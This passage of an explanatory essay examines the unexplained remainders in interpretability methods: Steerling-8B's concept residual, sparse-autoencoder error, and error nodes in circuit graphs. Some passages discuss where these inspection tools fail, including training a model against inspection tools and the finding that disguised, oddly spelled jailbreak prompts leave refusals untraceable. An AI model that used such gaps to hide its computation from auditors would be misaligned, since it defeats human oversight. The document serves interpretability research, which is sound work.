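The first two terms split further into one contribution per concept. The split is exact, as Guide Labs stresses, but only because *ε* contains everything the concepts miss. Random concept vectors would give an equally exact split, with a larger remainder. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder could absorb most of the prediction and leave the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". When the model is running normally, the three parts add back up to *h*, so removing the whole concept module would not change any output. Whether the concepts matter therefore depends on how training shaped *h*.

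Several parts of the training discourage use of the remainder:

- A concept loss rewards the model for detecting the known concepts. The labels say only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the model combines its estimates for the individual tokens. Two tokens at 0.5 each give 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 for the passage.
- A reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to match whatever the labelled concepts leave out of *h*. A perfect match would bring *ε* to zero.
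- An independence loss penalises correlation between the known and the discovered parts, so that they don't both represent the same information.
- Dropout randomly suppresses *ε* while the model learns to predict text. Guide Labs set the rate at 10 percent for the main training run and 30 percent for a shorter second phase.

The reconstruction and independence losses adjust only the part of the network that computes the discovered concepts. Dropout affects the other layers too, because a model that relies on *ε* makes worse predictions whenever *ε* is missing. In the second phase, Guide Labs also limited each position to 32 known and 128 discovered concepts, which keeps the list of contributions short enough for a person to read.

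### How large the remainder is

Madsen and colleagues measure the result with a score called concept contribution:

(|*k*·*w*| + |*u*·*w*|) / (|*k*·*w*| + |*u*·*w*| + |*ε*·*w*|)

Averaged over many predictions, the share of the total that comes from outside the remainder rose from 0.62 early in the main training run to 0.85 at the end, then to 0.876 after the second phase and 0.893 after training on instructions. After that last stage, the remainder supplies a little over a tenth of the total.

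People do not necessarily understand the other nine-tenths. The score counts discovered concepts as explained, but these get their names only after training, and any that nobody can name are still unexplained components. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) checks whether the tokens each discovered concept promotes most share a theme. Some concepts are easy to name, such as British spellings or broken Unicode characters. But on a coherence score computed from the model's own vectors, most discovered concepts fall between 0.20 and 0.30, while most known concepts fall between 0.35 and 0.45.

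Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller versions with widely varying amounts of computing power, and concept contribution generally rose with scale. It is less clear where the rise ends. A curve they fitted using only computing power levels off at 1.0, which would mean that the remainder eventually disappears. It predicted 0.915 for Steerling, but they measured 0.876 after the second phase. Another curve, which treated model size and amount of training text separately, matched the small models much better and predicted 0.844. It levels off at about 0.86, which would leave the remainder with around 14 percent however large the model became. Steerling's latest score is already slightly above that predicted limit, so neither curve is a safe guide to much larger models.

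Madsen and colleagues tried removing the remainder from Guide Labs' design altogether, using a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. It predicted text worse from the start than the version with a remainder, and never caught up. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation from four options, it scored about 31 percent, compared with 36 percent for the version with a remainder. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the model lost a large share of its gain over guessing. Its concept contribution was 1.0, the maximum, because there was no remainder to count.

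Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), seems to suggest the opposite, reporting that removing the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But that model had learned with a remainder available, and dropout had prepared it for the remainder's absence, whereas the smaller model never had one. Perhaps the remainder matters mostly during learning, when it gives the training process a direct route to the layers below. Benchmark averages can also hide changes, since some answers may get better while others get worse.

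### When a small remainder decides

Even an accurate average can mislead someone who wants to explain one particular output. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens with these contributions:

| | Known concepts | Discovered concepts | Remainder | Logit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Token A | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Token B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| B minus A | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.4 | +0.3 |

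The model chooses token B, but without the remainder it would have chosen A, because the concepts slightly favour A, by 4.0 to 3.9. The remainder supplies 0.6 of B's 4.5, or 13 percent, which is close to Steerling's average. Someone who saw only the breakdown for B would see that concepts account for 87 percent of its score, and would probably conclude, wrongly, that the concepts explain the choice.

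Explaining why B beat A requires dividing up the difference between their scores, not B's score alone. In the bottom row, the remainder contributes 0.4 to that difference, which is more than the whole margin of 0.3, so A would have won without it. The same 13 percent of B's score could also have been harmless. If the remainder had added 0.6 to both tokens, it would not have affected the choice, and if A's logit had been 1.5, B would have won comfortably with or without it.

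SIS handles this case better than concept contribution because it measures whether the prediction changes. Someone auditing Steerling could apply the same test to every token by setting the unexplained remainder to zero and recording whether a different token ranks first. This would identify the close decisions that the remainder determined. It would miss cases where the remainder made a risky token much more likely but not top-ranked, even though the model might still sample that token.

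### Whether the concepts mean what their names say

Leakage is a problem for Steerling too. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" whose vector also carries information about gender. The concept's reported contribution would still be exactly right, but its name would be incomplete, and an auditor searching the list of concepts for gender would find nothing.

As a precaution, Guide Labs often replaced the model's own estimates of the known concepts with the true labels during the main training run, because true labels can't carry hidden information. It gradually stopped doing this in the second phase because no such labels exist when people use the model. It also tested the concepts' names. People who saw the characteristic words of a concept rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, and names written by other people 3.50. But those words came from the labelled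 text, so the ratings are little evidence of what the trained vectors carry. In a separate test, a language model compared each concept's name with the tokens its vector promotes most, and gave an average score of 3.77 out of 5 after the second phase. This test could catch a badly wrong name, but would easily miss a faint trace of gender in "sports".

Not everyone thinks leakage has to be removed. Marcou and colleagues cite work by Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, one of their co-authors, that separates harmful leakage from a benign kind, which preserves useful information while still letting corrections work. This is a reasonable defence if the goal is an accurate model that people can correct, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know that a decision didn't use gender.

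A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, makes a different objection, arguing that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The post calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model against the tools people use to inspect it. Such training could teach the model to produce the readings the tool is meant to find while computing its decisions in parts the tool doesn't inspect.

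Taken literally, the objection fails, because each concept's contribution is part of the sum that produces the logit. Subtracting only that contribution changes the logit by exactly that amount. But the same would be true of a meaningless vector, so better evidence has to come from changing a concept and looking at what the model writes. Madsen and colleagues did this by adding a concept's vector to the model's earlier layers. After the main training run, they tested 72 concepts and had a language model rate how strongly each appeared in the text, from 0 to 2. The average rose from 0.03 to 1.07, so the vectors had some of the intended meaning. However, the text became less fluent, and roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength, a problem that Madsen and colleagues associate with rarer concepts.

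Guide Labs then trained the model to respond when someone adds a concept. The score rose to 1.25, and fluency improved. The training makes Steerling easier to control, but it weakens the test as evidence about how the model normally works. A model can learn to write about sports whenever someone adds the "sports" vector and still use that vector for other things the rest of the time.

The largest unexplained component in Steerling is the stack of 32 layers that computes *h*. The concept module holds only about 4 percent of the model's parameters. Ordinary concept bottlenecks usually have the same limitation, because an unexplained neural network estimates their concepts. Madsen and colleagues promise answers to particular questions, such as which concepts contributed to an output and which words in the prompt influenced it, but they explicitly don't claim to make every neuron or attention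 head understandable. To measure a prompt word's influence, they gradually replace a blank token with the real one and track how the logit changes. This comparison is fairer in Steerling than it would be in most language models, because blank tokens appeared throughout Steerling's training.

If the refund shop used a model like this, its engineer might learn that a concept named "sympathy" pushed the model towards approving the refund, and that the words about the hospital stay had a strong influence. A normal model's log would contain considerably less. The engineer still wouldn't know how the layers got from the hospital stay to "sympathy", or what else might activate that concept.

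## What remains when activations are broken into features

Guide Labs built Steerling with a component for whatever its concepts missed. Most language models have neither such a component nor a list of concepts, so researchers fit a dictionary of features to a model's activations after training. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that reconstructs each activation from a few features in a large dictionary.

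### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two steps. The encoder reads an activation *x* and computes a strength for every feature, which is zero for nearly all of them. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *x̂* is the reconstruction, the *d*s are the directions, the *f*s are the strengths and *b* is a fixed offset. The number of features, *m*, is much larger than the number of coordinates in *x*, often tens of thousands compared with a few thousand.

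Nobody tells the SAE which features to look for. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce a loss, averaged over millions of activations:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + … + *f*ₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using features, weighted by *λ*. Without the penalty, the SAE could reproduce every activation using almost any large set of directions, and there would be no reason to expect the individual features to mean anything. Some later designs apply a fixed penalty for each active feature, however strong it is. Another, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features.

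The error term is what the reconstruction misses:

*e* = *x* − *x̂*

It is a whole vector, with a new value at every token. Adding it back restores the original activation exactly, so researchers can also give it a node of its own in a graph of the computation. To measure its size over a whole dataset, they use the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = Σ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / Σ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²

where *x̄* is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always returned the average would get 1.

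### Small errors with large effects

Suppose a model produces the activation (3, 4, 1), and a TopK SAE can use only one feature to reconstruct it. The SAE's dictionary contains the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first, at strength 5, gives (3, 4, 0). The second would have a strength of only 1, so the SAE drops it. The error term is (0, 0, 1), with a squared length of 1, while the activation's squared length is 9 + 16 + 1 = 26. If the average activation is zero, the unexplained share is 1/26, or about 4 percent. But if the reconstruction replaces the activation, a later component that reads only the third coordinate receives 0 instead of 1 and loses its entire input.

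A reconstruction of (3, 3, 1) would have the same squared error and keep the third coordinate intact. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) proves more generally that two reconstructions can match in squared error and sparsity, yet each can preserve information that the other loses. Deshpande then added a term to the training loss that penalises losing linearly readable information. On GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, this reduced the distortion of such information by about 11 percent without increasing the squared error. However, the new SAEs did worse on a task about who receives an object in a sentence, and a test on another model showed no improvement in reading concepts from a few features.

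Real models also have small parts with large effects. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Wes Gurnee and others split a model's vectors for various concepts in two. One part combined a few directions that strongly affect which words the model writes, and typically held only 6 or 7 percent of the variance. Swapping this part for the same part of another concept's vector put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when everything else was swapped. The experiment used a company's private models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication. The experiment also didn't test whether SAEs capture the small part or leave it in the error term.

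Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is a poor guide to how useful a sparse autoencoder (SAE) will be for predicting behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one place in Gemma-3 1B, a small Google model, and tested how well the effects of individual features predict what happens when several change together. The correlations between FVU and two measures of failure ranged from −0.11 to 0.03, so the SAEs with lower FVU had almost no advantage.

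Even zero reconstruction error doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. Suppose the model uses a single direction *v*, and an SAE has two features that each point 60 degrees away from *v*, on opposite sides. Adding them at equal strength cancels the sideways parts and gives *v* exactly, although neither feature is *v*. Removing one leaves an error as long as *v*. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many SAEs can reconstruct a single direction perfectly in similar ways.

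Choosing the SAE with the smallest error can mean rejecting one with the correct features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) built artificial activations from known features and compared trained SAEs with one that had exactly those features. At some sparsity levels, the trained SAEs had lower squared error, although their features were mixtures that barely resembled the real ones.

### Why the error is not zero

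The simplest reason part of an activation goes unexplained is that the dictionary has too few features. Leask and colleagues took features from a larger SAE and inserted them into a smaller one trained on the same model. Some of them improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. But larger dictionaries have gaps too. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60 percent of them.

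Rare concepts are hard for an SAE to capture because it is trained to reduce its average error, and a feature that is active once in a billion tokens hardly affects that average. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites an estimate that capturing such a concept reliably may take a dictionary of about a billion features.

The sparsity penalty creates errors even when the dictionary contains every necessary feature. In the earlier example of (3, 4, 1), suppose the loss above, with *λ* = 2, replaces TopK. For the first feature, training minimises (5 − *f*)² + 2*f*, which is lowest at *f* = 4 rather than 5. For the second, it minimises (1 − *f*)² + 2*f*, which is lowest at zero. The reconstruction is (2.4, 3.2, 0) and the squared error is 2, half from shrinking the first feature and half from dropping the second. Newer designs shrink features less. Still, a feature that is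 active on most inputs is penalised on most inputs, so leaving it in the error term can give a lower total loss.

Other errors arise because a feature isn't a single direction. Shi and colleagues review evidence that some models arrange days and months around circles, and that one model tracks the number of characters in a line of text along a curve. An SAE can cover a circle with features that each point at one part of it. If there are 12 evenly spaced features and only one is active at a time, a point halfway between two of them is 15 degrees from each, and the SAE misses sin² 15°, or 6.7 percent, of the point's squared length. Doubling the number of features reduces this to 1.7 percent, but a reader then has to interpret 24 features that together represent one circle.

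### Splitting the dark matter

Researchers call this unexplained variance "dark matter". The most detailed study of it is still *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* by Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024). They used published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations from ordinary text, to test whether a linear map could predict the error term from the original activation.

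The reason for asking is that a missing feature should leave a simple trace. Suppose the model has a feature with direction *d*, whose strength is a weighted sum *r*·*x* of the activation's coordinates. If the SAE lacks this feature, the error contains (*r*·*x*)*d*, which is a linear function of *x*. Errors from the SAE's own decisions about which features to switch on have no reason to be linear. So Engels and colleagues fitted the best linear map *B*, ignoring a constant, and divided the error in two:

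linear error = *Bx*

nonlinear error = *e* − *Bx*

Their headline result is that a linear map could predict about half of the error vector and over 90 percent of its norm, or length. Depending on the SAE, the share of variance predicted ranged from 15 to 72 percent for the error vector and from 70 to 95 percent for its squared norm. The norm result means that researchers can use the activation to predict fairly accurately how large the error will be on a given token, not that they can account for nine-tenths of the error. Shi and colleagues add that "about half" is an average over coordinates, some of which vary much more than others, so it is not necessarily half of the total error. Predicting the error also doesn't interpret it, since the map *B* has no named parts and needs the original activation to work.

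The linear error shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers, with the number of active features held fixed, the nonlinear error stayed about the same size. This fits the idea that larger SAEs gradually learn the missing linear features but not whatever makes up the nonlinear error. Large SAEs also made their largest errors mostly on the same tokens as small ones.

To test whether the two parts differed, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. The SAEs left 54 percent of the variance unexplained for the linear error and 59 percent for the nonlinear error. Features from the linear error were also about 5 percentage points easier for a language model to describe in words. These differences are in the expected direction but fairly small, and even the linear error, supposedly the simple part, was hard to break into features.

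Replacing an activation with its reconstruction increases the model's loss, meaning that the model predicts the next token less well. Engels and colleagues also added back either the linear or the nonlinear error and measured how much of this increase it reversed. Each part helped roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a little extra from the linear part. So leaving out the nonlinear error makes the model's predictions worse, at least on average.

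Neither remedy they tried removed much of the error. The first, a slower method of choosing features, searches the dictionary afresh for each activation instead of relying on the encoder. It reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. The second used SAEs from earlier parts of the model to predict the error in a later part, and accounted for 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10 percent of the total error.

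### Are SAE errors worse than random errors?

In 2024, before the dark matter study, Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. He then moved each original activation the same distance in a random direction. The SAE errors changed the probabilities about two to four and a half times as much as the random shifts did. This suggested that SAEs were systematically missing things the model relied on.

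The problem was the choice of random direction. Activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in most others, so a direction chosen uniformly at random is mostly one in which they hardly vary. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, which gives a direction in which real activations do vary. They also tried artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as real ones. Most of the gap disappeared in both comparisons, but the results still differed between layers, and nobody has a clear explanation for why.

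So SAE errors do about as much damage as a realistic change of the same size, which can be considerable. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found something similar with a different method. It moved activations gradually towards other activations, or towards SAE reconstructions of them, and recorded when the model's behaviour changed sharply. The results were almost identical, but the change came slightly later with the reconstructions, which suggests a small loss of information.

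### Larger, narrower and differently structured dictionaries

Making dictionaries larger helps, but at a falling rate. Shi and colleagues give the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted for one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708*m*^(−0.317)

The curve gives about 31 percent unexplained for 16,384 features and about 22 percent for 1,048,576, which is 64 times as many. It never falls below 18.6 percent, although that limit is extrapolated beyond the measured sizes, and a different kind of SAE might leave less unexplained. The effect on a model can be much larger than one would expect from such percentages. O'Neill and colleagues cite a test in which researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

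Some researchers have used narrower dictionaries to reach rare concepts. In 2024, Muhamed and colleagues took a general SAE and continued its training on physics text. The resulting features covered more of the rare physics words than continued training on general text did. They also tried a "tilted" loss, which gives extra weight to the passages with the worst reconstructions:

tilted loss = (1/*t*) · log(average of e^(*t* · loss))

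If nine passages each have a loss of 1 and the tenth has a loss of 5, the ordinary average is 1.4. With *t* = 2, the tilted loss is about 3.9, so training puts much more weight on learning whatever is in the tenth passage.

In 2025, O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers, using about 50 million tokens. These SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more variance than general ones of the same size, and included features for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations. The remaining error was smaller, and a linear map predicted less of it. This supports the view that much of the linear error consists of features that an SAE could learn with enough capacity. The nonlinear part of the error was no smaller, and by their measure it was larger.

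O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the field should reconsider general-purpose dictionaries. A dictionary trained on text from one domain makes sense for a hospital that wants to know how a model handles diagnoses. It is less helpful for someone looking for behaviour that nobody expected, because they would have to know in advance which text to train it on.

Changing the structure of the dictionary has had mixed results. A wide SAE may have one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Since "short" always begins with S, the "short" feature can represent both facts, so the SAE can activate one fewer feature by leaving the S feature off for that word. Researchers call this absorption, and it need not increase reconstruction error. Shi and colleagues report that on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, widening dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved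 reconstruction for every design but worsened absorption for all except the Matryoshka SAE. That design has to produce a usable reconstruction from the first part of its dictionary alone, which helps keep general features general.

Most changes to SAE design so far have not solved the problem of representing curved features. In a 2026 study that Shi and colleagues describe, five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B needed many more features to cover a curved structure than the structure had dimensions.

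### Information that the features miss

These measurements don't show whether the error term contains information needed for a particular task. Researchers can investigate this by comparing features with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a chosen property from an activation. Shi and colleagues describe such a comparison on a small model trained on chess moves. Probes on the full activations scored 0.98 for reading the positions of the pieces. Rebuilding the board from SAE features scored 0.85 at best, and a stricter test that looked for a single feature matching each property scored 0.48. Some of the missing information may be in the error term, and the rest may be spread over too many features for these tests to find.

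A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, trained probes directly on the error term. Their preliminary report, *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, describes how these probes at first seemed slightly more accurate than probes on the whole activation. With a more reliable training method, probes on the whole activation were more accurate. The first result probably came from badly chosen training settings.

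Their main experiment tested subject-verb agreement. After "The girl that the assistants hate", Gemma 2 2B should continue with a singular verb such as "goes", although the nearest noun is plural. The team applied an SAE to the residual stream at each layer. At the last word before the verb, they replaced the error terms in all but the final two layers with their averages over the dataset. They scored the result on a scale where 0 is a model with every part averaged out in this way and 1 is the normal model. With those error terms averaged out, the model scored 0.13, so the features alone preserved little of its performance, even on such a common piece of grammar.

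The team suspected that the error terms helped compute a feature for plural subjects at layer 18. Restoring that one feature to its normal value was not enough, but restoring the 25 most important features in layers 18 and 19 raised the score to between 0.75 and 0.85. Much of the error terms' effect on the verb therefore seems to pass through features that later SAEs capture.

It is less clear what the error terms contain. They may hold ordinary features that the SAEs never learned, but the team found it odd that about a dozen SAEs in a row would miss something so common. The team preferred the idea that the model builds some features gradually over several layers, so an SAE trained on one layer can't detect a partly built one. They tried to test this with crosscoders, dictionaries that cover several layers at once, but too many of the crosscoders' features never became active.

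Another possibility is that removing the error terms disrupts the grammar because it produces activations unlike any the model normally computes, even though no particular information is lost. Restoring the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately might help distinguish these explanations. If restoring the linear part alone corrected the verb, missing features would be the more likely explanation.

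## Error nodes in circuit graphs

The AI Safety Camp team could average out error terms layer by layer because it borrowed a method that treats each one as a separate part of the network. Marks, Rager and colleagues developed this method in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) to find circuits, the parts of a network that together produce one behaviour. Earlier circuits mostly consisted of attention heads, MLPs or neurons, which tend to do several unrelated jobs. Marks and colleagues built theirs from SAE features and added nodes for the error terms.

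### Turning an error term into a node

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. While the model runs, a program overwrites each activation with its features plus its error term. This leaves the network's values unchanged but separates the features from the error, so software can calculate how each affects the output.

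To measure effects, the method compares two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The score *m* is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". A node's effect is the change in *m* when the model reads the first prompt but the node takes its value from the second. Running the model once for every node would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effect from a slope:

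effect ≈ (slope of *m* with respect to the node) · (change in the node's value)

The two factors, the change and the slope, are single numbers for a feature and vectors for an error node. If the error changes by (0.2, −0.1) and the slopes are (3, 1), the estimated effect is (0.2 × 3) + (−0.1 × 1) = 0.5. Effects for errors and features are therefore on the same scale, so a single threshold can be used to choose which of them stay in the circuit. The simple estimate was too low in some early layers, so Marks and colleagues used a slower version that takes slopes at ten points between the two values.

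Counting error nodes is a poor way to judge how much of a circuit is unexplained. A feature node is one number, but an error node in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512 numbers, which could contain many missing features. Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes generally accounted for less of the total effect in circuits from better SAEs, and suggested using that share to judge SAEs.

### Removing the error nodes

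Marks and colleagues tested their circuits on four kinds of subject-verb agreement. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Some of those fewer than 100 nodes were error nodes, so the researchers also tested the circuits without them.

Removing the error nodes for MLP and attention outputs did limited damage. Removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance it could reach with any number of features. The AI Safety Camp team later found the same difference in Gemma 2 2B, a much larger model.

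Removing SAE errors from the residual stream does more damage than removing them from MLP outputs. This is probably because an MLP output is only part of what one layer adds, while the residual stream is the running total that carries everything earlier layers computed to later ones. If the residual SAE at layer 3 misses something that layer 1 wrote, removing the error takes that information away from every later layer. Removing the error at layer 4 then takes away whatever else that layer's SAE misses.

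The error nodes in this model could not do the task by themselves either. When Marks and colleagues removed just a few features from a circuit and left every error node in place, the model could no longer choose the right verb.

Circuits with error nodes can still be useful. Marks and colleagues took a classifier of people's professions trained on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person looked through the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent, and the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 percent, where 50 would mean no relationship. A person can remove only the features they can read, so this editing would miss any information about gender in the error terms, though here there was evidently too little of it to matter much.

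### From SAEs to transcoders

SAE features describe what an activation contains at one place in the model. They are less convenient for describing how one activation leads to the next, because the MLP in between is non-linear. Suppose part of an MLP outputs *a* + *b* − 3, or zero if that is negative. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 2, the output is 1. Removing either *a* or *b* lowers it to 0. Each input therefore seems to account for the whole output, and the two effects add up to 2, twice the actual output.

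A transcoder avoids this problem because its features replace the MLP's computation. It is a sparse network similar to an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. The error term is then the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's prediction.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from Anthropic, used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer *n* is therefore a sum over layers:

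*ŷ*(*n*) = *D*(1→*n*) *a*(1) + … + *D*(*n*→*n*) *a*(*n*)

Here *a*(1) holds the feature strengths at layer 1, and the matrix *D*(1→*n*) turns them into a contribution to layer *n*. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was still 21.7 percent.

### Building a copy that matches on one prompt

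Ameisen and colleagues first replaced every MLP in an 18-layer research model with transcoder features and ran the resulting model without correcting its errors. They tested it on prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence, and it chose the same next token as the original on half of them. The mismatches arose partly because an error in an early layer changes the inputs of later layers, which then make further errors.

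For a closer match, they build what they call a local replacement model, which is specific to one prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its internal values.
2. Replace each MLP with transcoder features.
3. Freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each column takes from the others, and the numbers by which the model divides activations to normalise their size. Both keep their recorded values.
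4. At every layer and token, add the recorded MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction.

Freezing makes the effect of one feature on another a simple multiplication, but the graph then cannot explain why the attention heads attended to particular tokens. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the same procedure with a separate transcoder for each layer of the open Qwen-3 models.

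The finished copy reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly on that prompt. At the first MLP, it receives the same input as the original, so the transcoder makes the prediction *ŷ* and the error fills the gap:

*ŷ* + (*y* − *ŷ*) = *y*

The next layer therefore also receives its usual input, and the same is true of each later layer up to the logits. As with Steerling's three-part split, the exactness doesn't depend on the quality of the parts. If the transcoder were filled with random numbers, the result would still be exact, but the error terms would be larger.

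A toy example shows what the exactness leaves open. Suppose an MLP squares its input, and the recorded prompt gives it the number 3. Here are three transcoders, each with the error that makes it exact at 3:

| Transcoder's formula | Prediction at 3 | Error added | Copy at 3 | Copy at 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2*x* | 6 | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| 3*x* | 9 | 0 | 9 | 12 |

The true answers are 9 and 16. All three copies are right at 3 and wrong at 4, including the one that needs no error node. So a small error node does not prove that a transcoder has learned the model's own method. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. To find out whether the copy works as the original does, researchers have to change something in both and compare the results.

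### What happens without the correction

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, measured how much the correction matters in Llama 2 7B Chat. Their main subject was jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules. To check their graphs, they compared the model's probabilities with those of a transcoder-based copy, using KL divergence. For each possible next token, let *p* be the original's probability and *q* the copy's:

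KL = sum of *p* · log(*p*/*q*)

The score is 0 when the probabilities are identical. Over 10 samples, the mean was 0.0014 with error nodes and 46.96 without them. A copy that ignored the prompt and gave all 32,000 of Llama 2's tokens the same probability would score at most log 32,000, or about 10.4. If Wagle and colleagues used the usual per-token definition of the score, their copy without error nodes did much worse than one that treated every token as equally likely.

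They take the result as validation for including error nodes, and it does show that their graphs would be badly wrong without them. But the tiny figure with error nodes is close to what the construction guarantees, so it is no evidence that the features are right. The huge figure without error nodes probably has more to do with these particular transcoders than with language models in general, because the transcoders had only 4,096 features per layer and, according to an appendix, explained 21 percent of the variance at layer 3 and 44 percent at layer 5. Ameisen and colleagues' much larger transcoder matched the original model's token half the time without any correction.

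### Arrows out, but none in

Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph from the local replacement model. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely output tokens. The weight of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's strength times a fixed number. To weight an arrow from an error node, they carry the error vector forward through the frozen parts of the model and measure how far it points in the direction the later feature detects.

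A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming arrows. Suppose a feature receives 6 from earlier features, 1 from a token and 3 from an error node, for a total of 10. A researcher can investigate what activated the earlier features. Error nodes, however, "pop out of nowhere", as Ameisen and colleagues write. The 3 is just as exact as the other inputs, but the researcher can't trace it any further back.

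Error nodes have no incoming arrows because the copy of the model treats each error as a recorded constant, so changing an earlier feature in the copy doesn't change the error. In the original model, the same change would usually alter the error too, because the MLP's output depends on its input. The missing arrows are therefore a product of the method.

Marks and colleagues' graphs do have arrows into error nodes. The researchers can estimate how an earlier feature affects an error and how that error affects the verb, so a path can continue through a node that nobody understands. However, these arrows are approximations based on slopes, while Ameisen and colleagues' arrows are exact for the frozen copy. If an arrow links a "plural" feature to an error node, the error depends on plurality in this context, but it may also contain much other information.

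Error nodes are dead ends, and they do more harm on long paths. If they supply a tenth of the input at every step, then after seven steps only 0.9⁷, or 48 percent, of the influence comes through features alone. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer had a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The graph made with a cross-layer transcoder combined them into features at layer 1, so a missing feature could break the path in fewer places.

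However, the shorter path may misrepresent the model. In the longer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then strengthened each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph is less accurate even though it has fewer gaps.

An experiment on the original model can also support a path in the graph, regardless of what the error nodes around it contribute. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 14B the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", and it continued with "an". In the graph, features for "accountant" fed into features that promote "an", so the model seemed to have selected the article to suit a noun it had not yet written. When they set such planning features to zero in the original model, "an" became less likely on prompts where the model had correctly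 produced it.

### Which errors get a node

Researchers choose which reconstruction errors to show as nodes. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to diffusion models that generate images from text. It gives each MLP's reconstruction error a node with outgoing arrows only, as Ameisen and colleagues do. But it sums the reconstruction terms for attention and various constants into one number for each target feature, which it excludes from the decomposition. A reader who looked only at the error nodes would miss any influence included in that number.

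A graph may also need no error nodes because it explains a substitute for the model being studied. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoder features to capture the difference between a base model and a target model trained to reason. Its graphs explain responses that the base model writes with these features added. They need no error nodes because they don't have to match the target model's own responses. The paper notes that explaining the target model's responses would require error nodes. A reader can therefore conclude little from the absence of error nodes without knowing which system wrote the text.

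### A refusal nobody could trace

Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which error nodes made up most of the relevant part of a graph. A user asks for malicious software in a message with scrambled spelling and irregular capital letters, and the model refuses. Features related to refusal are active where the model's answer begins. But almost all the nodes on the words of the request are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its cause.

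They find this unsurprising, because the prompt is very different from typical text and the transcoder was likely to predict the model's activity badly. The same is probably true of many jailbreaks, since people often disguise a harmful request by making it look unusual. Attribution graphs may therefore be least informative on some of the prompts that safety researchers most want to understand.

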